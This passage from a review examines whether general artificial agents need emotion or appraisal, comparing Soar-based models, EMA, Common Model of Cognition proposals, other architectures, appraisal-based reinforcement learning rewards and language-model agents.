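Marinier and Laird had come closer to a controlled test with an earlier model, Soar-Emote, described in *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings*. Its agents throw water balloons to each other and make supportive or critical remarks. Marinier and Laird disabled the biological, cognitive and social parts of the model in turn and found that each contributed to the agents' behaviour. This kind of test can show that a part changes behaviour, but the change may not be an improvement.

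### How the model differs from EMA

Soar-Emote took its account of appraisal and coping from EMA and added a simulated body with a temperature and levels of exertion and pain. Marinier and Laird objected that EMA generates emotions through rules, in the same way as any other knowledge, and they moved this step into a fixed mechanism of the architecture. The 2009 model keeps a fixed mechanism for turning the active frame into an emotion but has almost no body. It differs from EMA in several other ways:

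| | EMA | 2009 Soar model |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal frames | many full frames at once, of which attention selects one | a partial frame for each stimulus, of which the agent completes only the one it attends to |
| Emotion | categories such as hope and fear | a point in a continuous space |
| Intensity | greatest when an outcome is certain | greatest when an outcome is surprising |
| Mood | total of the current frames | decaying average of past emotions |
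| Coping | many strategies, including changes of belief | giving up a goal |

The single active frame saves computation, which Marinier and colleagues count as an advantage. But it also limits the agent to one emotion at a time, so the agent can't weigh hope against fear as EMA does. The Soar model also has no counterpart to EMA's wishful thinking or shifting of blame.

Marinier, Laird and Lewis think the programs differ most importantly in what each would lose if someone replaced its appraisal process. In Em, the OCC-based system for story characters, one module turns a description of the situation into emotions. A programmer could replace it with a module that produced the same emotions by another method, and the rest of the program would run as before. EMA is a partial exception because its coping strategies need the individual appraisals. In the Soar model, Attend also reads variables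 such as goal relevance directly, so an emotion label would not be enough.

### Appraisal information and feeling

This difference is the basis for the paper's strongest claim, that appraisals are a required part of cognition and "cannot be replaced by some other emotion generation theory". The argument from PEACTIDM does support a claim about what information an agent needs. An agent that can process only one of several stimuli has to choose one somehow, and will usually do better with a measure of what matters. An agent that relies on predictions also needs to notice when they fail.

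The information may not have to take the form of Scherer's variables. Marinier and colleagues expect that other comprehensive appraisal theories would also work, and their agent omits five of the 16 variables. Two more never change in the mazes, where the causal agent is always "nature" and the causal motive is always "chance".

Intend also relies on appraisals less than the argument implies. In the mazes, the agent moves in a direction if the way is open and does not lead directly away from the goal. It computes control and conduciveness from these facts, but it could use the facts directly. Appraisal values do affect which direction the agent attends to. But an agent that attended at random could still get through the mazes, and it might be no slower, since the weights draw the agent's attention to walls.

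The case for emotion, mood and feeling is weaker. Marinier and colleagues regard them as a natural way to make an agent give up, but concede that this "could be accomplished without emotions, moods, and feelings". In the draft that Laird included in the project report, the passage introducing them describes these details as "not about the functional needs of the agent" as explained up to that point. The first two mazes support this, because the agent cannot give up in them and its feelings do not directly affect what it does.

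On their account, feeling gives the agent a summary of the present and recent past that does not depend on the task. A rule such as "consider giving up when things have been going badly" could then apply to a maze, a conversation or a repair job. This would be an advantage for a general agent, which can't have a separate stopping rule for every task. The maze study does not test this advantage because it covers only one kind of task.

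The draft also included a promise to show that emotion, mood and feeling are functional, for example in learning. Marinier followed this up in a doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), by exploring emotion as a source of reward for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The reward usually comes from the task, but in the thesis it comes from the agent's emotional state. Marinier also used the integration to automatically set two parameters, which control how much the agent changes after each experience and how often it tries something new.

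Feeling might help an agent learn when the only reward comes at the end of a maze, because the agent can use conduciveness to judge at each step whether it is making progress. But a programmer could also reward the agent directly for getting closer to the goal. The agent with feeling would have to do better than that simpler learner to show that the benefit comes from feeling itself and not just from the information that goes into it.

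## Do designers of general agents treat emotion as necessary or optional?

Working within a single architecture, Marinier, Laird and Lewis argued that cognition requires appraisal. The Common Model of Cognition, which Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom first published in 2017, is an attempt to settle such questions across architectures. It is an abstract statement of what a humanlike mind must contain, and it grew out of similarities between Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's Sigma.

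The model consists of a working memory, a long-term memory for skills, another for facts and experiences, and modules for perception and movement. Sixteen assumptions describe how these parts work. The model does not include emotion. Researchers add something only if the community agrees that humanlike cognition needs it.

### The proposal to add emotion

Larue, West and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition*, assert that rational adaptive behaviour cannot happen without emotion, though they present their paper as a first attempt and not as a consensus. They cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that people attach emotional tags, called somatic markers, to what they remember, and learn by updating these tags after good and bad outcomes. But Larue and colleagues also observe that the Common Model already attaches numbers to its memories, and that these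 could play the same role. An agent might therefore need something like somatic markers but not a new module for emotion.

Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) offer a more detailed design in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*. Rosenbloom, Laird, Lebiere and Andrea Stocco developed it from a sketch produced at a June 2022 workshop. The proposal divides emotion into cold, warm and hot aspects. Cold emotion is reasoning about emotion, such as working out who caused a loss. The model's existing parts can do this, and the proposal places the more complex kinds of appraisal here, including much of what EMA does. Hot emotion belongs to the body, which the model treats as a source of input. Warm emotion is built into the architecture, and the two modules they want to add are for this aspect.

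The first module, for metacognitive assessment, monitors the agent's other modules and their exchanges with working memory. It produces simple appraisals such as surprise and familiarity. The second module, for emotion, combines these with the complex appraisals and with signals from the body and the senses. It outputs a list of numbers, such as one for valence (how good or bad things are) and one for intensity. Rosenbloom and colleagues suggest that intensity could combine all the appraisals, while valence could be the difference between the positive and negative ones. For example, if intensity is a simple sum, a positive appraisal of 0.6 and a negative one of 0.2 would give an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of 0.4.

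The emotion module then changes how the rest of the mind works. It might alter which action the agent selects or which memory it retrieves, but Rosenbloom and colleagues do not specify how. They also leave open whether metacognitive assessment is a separate module, since the sensors for surprise and familiarity might be spread across the existing modules.

The workshop's attendees received two emails, one asking for informal comments and one with a questionnaire. Their replies did not produce a consensus even in this small group, so the wider community was not consulted. Emotion stays out of the Common Model for now because the model's rule requires consensus. People who agree that emotion is necessary may still disagree about the modules and the connections between them, so leaving it out is not a judgment that minds can do without it.

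The proposal also covers only humanlike minds, meaning human minds and others similar enough to model the same way. So it gives the designer of a general agent little guidance unless the agent has to work the way people do.

In July 2026, researchers presented a study that tested the proposal with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. In their baseline model, emotional content reached the rest of the network only through perception. They compared it with three alternatives, in which emotion acted on every module directly, altered the connections between modules, or did both. None differed significantly from the baseline. But the researchers had assumed that an emotion signal was present whenever the task showed people emotional material, and they concluded that this was unsafe. The result doesn't support the new module, but it is only weak evidence against it.

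### Emotion without a separate module

Other designers build emotion from mechanisms an agent has for other reasons. Sigma computes surprise and familiarity by monitoring its own learning, and desirability by comparing the current state with the goal. Surprise and desirability direct attention, which controls how much detail the system's internal messages carry. Rosenbloom and colleagues treat this as a precedent for their proposal. It could equally be a way to save computation, since the agent concentrates its effort where it has something to learn or gain, and an engineer unfamiliar with appraisal theory might add the same two measures for that reason.

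Ron Sun's architecture, CLARION, has subsystems for action, knowledge not tied to action, motivation and metacognition, but none specifically for emotion. In *Emotion*, Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2016) interpret emotion as primarily a matter of motivation, though it also involves the other subsystems. On this view, a designer who builds an agent with drives, goals and the ability to monitor itself has already built much of what emotion requires.

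In HCogAff, an architecture by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, emotions interrupt whatever the agent is doing. Larue and colleagues describe three levels in the architecture, from fast reactions at the bottom to a top level that manages the other two. Fright can interrupt processing at the reactive level, and more complex emotions can disrupt the top level's control. The idea that emotions act as interrupts goes back to Herbert Simon, and it gives emotion a function that any agent in a changing world needs. Larue and colleagues also cite Robert West and Jim Young's argument that rule-based architectures have trouble responding intelligently to unexpected interruptions unless they have separate modules running in parallel.

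Soar can sometimes interrupt an agent's thinking without any emotion. Suppose a robot is deliberating over which of several blocks to move when somebody takes away all but one. The rules that proposed moving the other blocks no longer match, so Soar withdraws those proposals, selects the remaining one and abandons the deliberation. The same mechanism may not cope with an interruption that no existing rule anticipates. Even if an agent needs an alarm for such cases, it may not need the loss of control that comes with human fright.

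Jin (2026), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, argues that Soar already performs the operations that make up emotions. Jin equates surprise with detecting an impasse, where Soar lacks the knowledge to proceed; nervousness with searching for a solution; and relief with storing the solution as a new rule. On this account, Soar lacks only a module that recognises these patterns.

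Jin extends the idea to any mind that compares outcomes with targets. The mind first looks for a new action that will reach the target. If it runs out of attempts, it lowers the target and tries again, and if that fails too, it gives up the goal. A runner who aims to finish a race in 50 minutes but takes 53 might go through these stages:

| What the runner does | Emotion in Jin's account |
|---|---|
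| Notices the slow time | Surprise |
| Tries new training methods | Nervousness |
| Finds one that restores the 50-minute time | Relief |
| Settles for 52 minutes | Sadness |
| Gives up racing | Grief |

A result better than the target leads to excitement while the runner tries to repeat it, and then to joy or disappointment.

The account explains why emotions might accompany problem-solving in any agent, but the labels fit Soar poorly because an impasse often isn't a surprise. When a Soar robot decides to fetch something and has no single rule for fetching, it reaches an impasse and uses the resulting subgoal to break the task into steps. Soar normally handles complex actions this way, so a module that labelled every impasse as surprise would report surprise often during routine work.

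The account also makes emotion optional in one sense, because the useful processes are searching and learning, and Soar already does both. Recognising the patterns would help only if the agent used the result, for instance to shorten a search that had become too intense. Jin thinks people use their emotions this way but does not test the idea in a program.

### Emotion in current versions of Soar

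In 2008, Laird's diagram of Soar 9 included an appraisal detector, which generated emotions, feelings and a reward for learning. Marinier and colleagues also included it in their diagram. Laird preferred the detector to ordinary rules because it could directly influence the architecture's other modules, an influence Laird expected to be critical. However, the same paper describes the role of emotion as open to debate.

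*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) does not include the appraisal detector in its diagram of Soar 9.6. It states that Soar has no built-in intrinsic reward, which is reward that an agent generates for itself, and describes the version with appraisal-based reward as experimental.

This doesn't mean that Laird had rejected emotion. The Soar 9 components of 2008 had never all run together in one system, and the later diagram also omits at least one other component, which formed new concepts by clustering. In the 2022 overview, Laird still lists emotion among the capabilities he considers important for humanlike agents, and rates Soar's support for it as partial. He suggests that emotion could supply rewards that work across tasks and identify situations an agent has to cope with. But he also raises the possibility that artificial agents "only need to fake it for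 interacting with humans".

Laird treats whether general agents need emotion as an open question, although he helped propose adding emotion to the Common Model. These positions are compatible because the Common Model describes humanlike minds, which may need components that other agents do not.

Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions, as well as tasks such as delivering objects and patrolling a building. Nothing in Laird's description of it involves emotion, but Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance. Laird thinks Soar most lacks the ability to start with innate knowledge and develop into an agent that is capable across many tasks. It is unknown whether appraisal would help with that. Rosie therefore shows that an agent can learn a variety of tasks without emotion, but leaves open whether an independent agent could do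 without it.

### Does appraisal improve performance?

Marinier's 2008 thesis used feeling as a source of reward, and other researchers have since tried similar rewards outside Soar. In *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built agents that learn to forage when they can perceive only part of their surroundings. Their reward includes four features, based on common appraisal variables, that evaluate different aspects of an agent's history with its environment. Sequeira and colleagues weighted these features to get the best performance. The resulting agents did better than standard ones that learned only from the goal, especially where limited perception was a handicap.

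This is better evidence of benefit than the maze study, because it includes agents without appraisal. It also suggests why appraisal might help. If two places look the same to an agent, a signal based on its history can distinguish them. But any well-chosen summary of that history might do this, whether or not it came from a theory of emotion.

In a related experiment, researchers used genetic programming to search for reward signals that improved an agent's performance. This method generates many candidate formulas and repeatedly varies the most successful ones. Appraisal theory did not guide the search, but the best signals resembled appraisal variables. They also remained useful in environments not used in the search, including versions of Pac-Man. This supports the view that a capable learner benefits from the kind of information that appraisal provides. It is weaker evidence about emotion,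 because the researchers judged the resemblance afterwards and the agents had nothing corresponding to a mood or an episode of fear.

Appraisal can also make an agent's choices worse. Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it to produce behaviour resembling anxiety and other disorders. The agents learn by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One of their appraisal variables is coping potential, which falls as more threats come into view:

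$$\text{coping potential} = 1 - \frac{\text{threats in view}}{\text{all threats}}$$

To produce anxiety, Prasad subtracts a penalty from the reward *r* whenever coping potential is low:

$$r' = r - w\,(1 - \text{coping potential})$$

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. If one of four threats is in view, coping potential is 0.75 and the agent loses a quarter of *w*. In the main test, the agent chooses between a valuable goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava and a safe goal worth 15 per cent as much. An ordinary PPO agent chose the valuable goal 73 per cent of the time. With the strongest penalty, the agent never did.

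Prasad then checked whether any penalty of that size would have the same effect. One version shuffled the appraisals so that the penalties no longer matched the agent's situation, another replaced them with random numbers, and a third used a different appraisal variable. In each case, most or all of the avoidance disappeared. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on the information in the appraisal, which was only the proportion of threats in view. A programmer could call this a danger signal without mentioning coping or anxiety.

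Even after the penalty was removed and the agent was trained further, it chose the valuable goal only 20 per cent of the time, because an agent that avoids the corridor never learns that it can get through safely. Avoidance can therefore outlast the signal that created it, and an observer who saw only the behaviour might wrongly infer that the agent was still afraid.

Prasad also gave an agent the appraisals without any penalty. This agent solved both test tasks every time, but so did the ordinary agent, which left no room for improvement. Two other disorders did not depend on appraisal. Prasad produced depression by penalizing movement and addiction by adding a bonus for visiting a "drug" location, and both effects also appeared in a three-dimensional environment where the agent had no appraisal input.

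*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026), by contrast, describes a design that has not been fully implemented, so it provides no measured gain. Its conversational agent has needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty and staying on good terms with the user, and tries to keep each one within an acceptable range. For example, a request for a summary of research on sleep and memory is so broad that the agent's need to reduce uncertainty rises sharply, and it asks a clarifying question before searching the literature.

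Mikeda and Goertzel's agent has feelings before it acts and emotions afterwards. A feeling, such as concern or curiosity, is a readable description of the agent's current needs and style of thinking. The designers intend feelings to prepare the agent's decision, but their formulas for appraising the situation, proposing actions and scoring them don't use the feeling as an input. The formulas directly use the needs and other variables that the feeling summarises, so a programmer could delete the feeling from the design as written and the agent would make the same choice.

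Emotion has a clearer function in the design. After an action, the agent compares the change in its needs with the change it expected, considers who was responsible, and uses the result to adjust its habits. Many learning programs also compare expected and actual outcomes, but they don't classify the difference as an emotion.

### Agents based on language models

Agents built on large language models now carry out long and varied tasks, such as writing software and researching a question. Mikeda and Goertzel point out that most such conversational agents have no explicit motivational architecture, and that any motivation is implicit in their instructions or training. The success of these agents is strong evidence against the view that a designer must build an appraisal module into a general agent.

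But training may have produced something equivalent. A model can better predict how a story about a frightened person will continue if it tracks what the person wants, what threatens that goal and what the person can do about the threat. Appraisal theorists list much the same variables. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks could also favour an internal signal of progress. An agent whose program has failed the same test five times will do better if it registers the lack of progress and tries something else.

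Representing an emotion is different from having a state that governs behaviour. A calm novelist can describe panic, and a language model might represent fear only in order to write about it. In the Common Model's terms, this would be cold emotion. A governing state would have to depend on the agent's own situation and change what the agent did, even in tasks where nobody mentioned emotion. An agent saying it is frustrated is weak evidence of such a state, because the agent could have learned from text what people say after repeated failures. Mikeda and Goertzel make a similar distinction when they ask for motivation that exists as a structure people can inspect, "not only as text the system can generate about itself".

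Interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of trained models, offers a way to tell the two apart. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that grows stronger as an agent's own task goes badly, then weaken it. If the agent began to repeat failed approaches, the pattern had been helping to govern its behaviour. As a control, they would also have to disturb unrelated activity by the same amount, much as Prasad tested scrambled appraisals. Even a positive result might reveal only a single estimate of progress, which is much simpler than the appraisal frames in EMA or the Soar model.

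Anyone who argues that emotion is necessary by appealing to learned states also has to say in advance what those states are and what an agent could not do without them. Otherwise every capable agent would count as having learned emotion, and none could be a counterexample.
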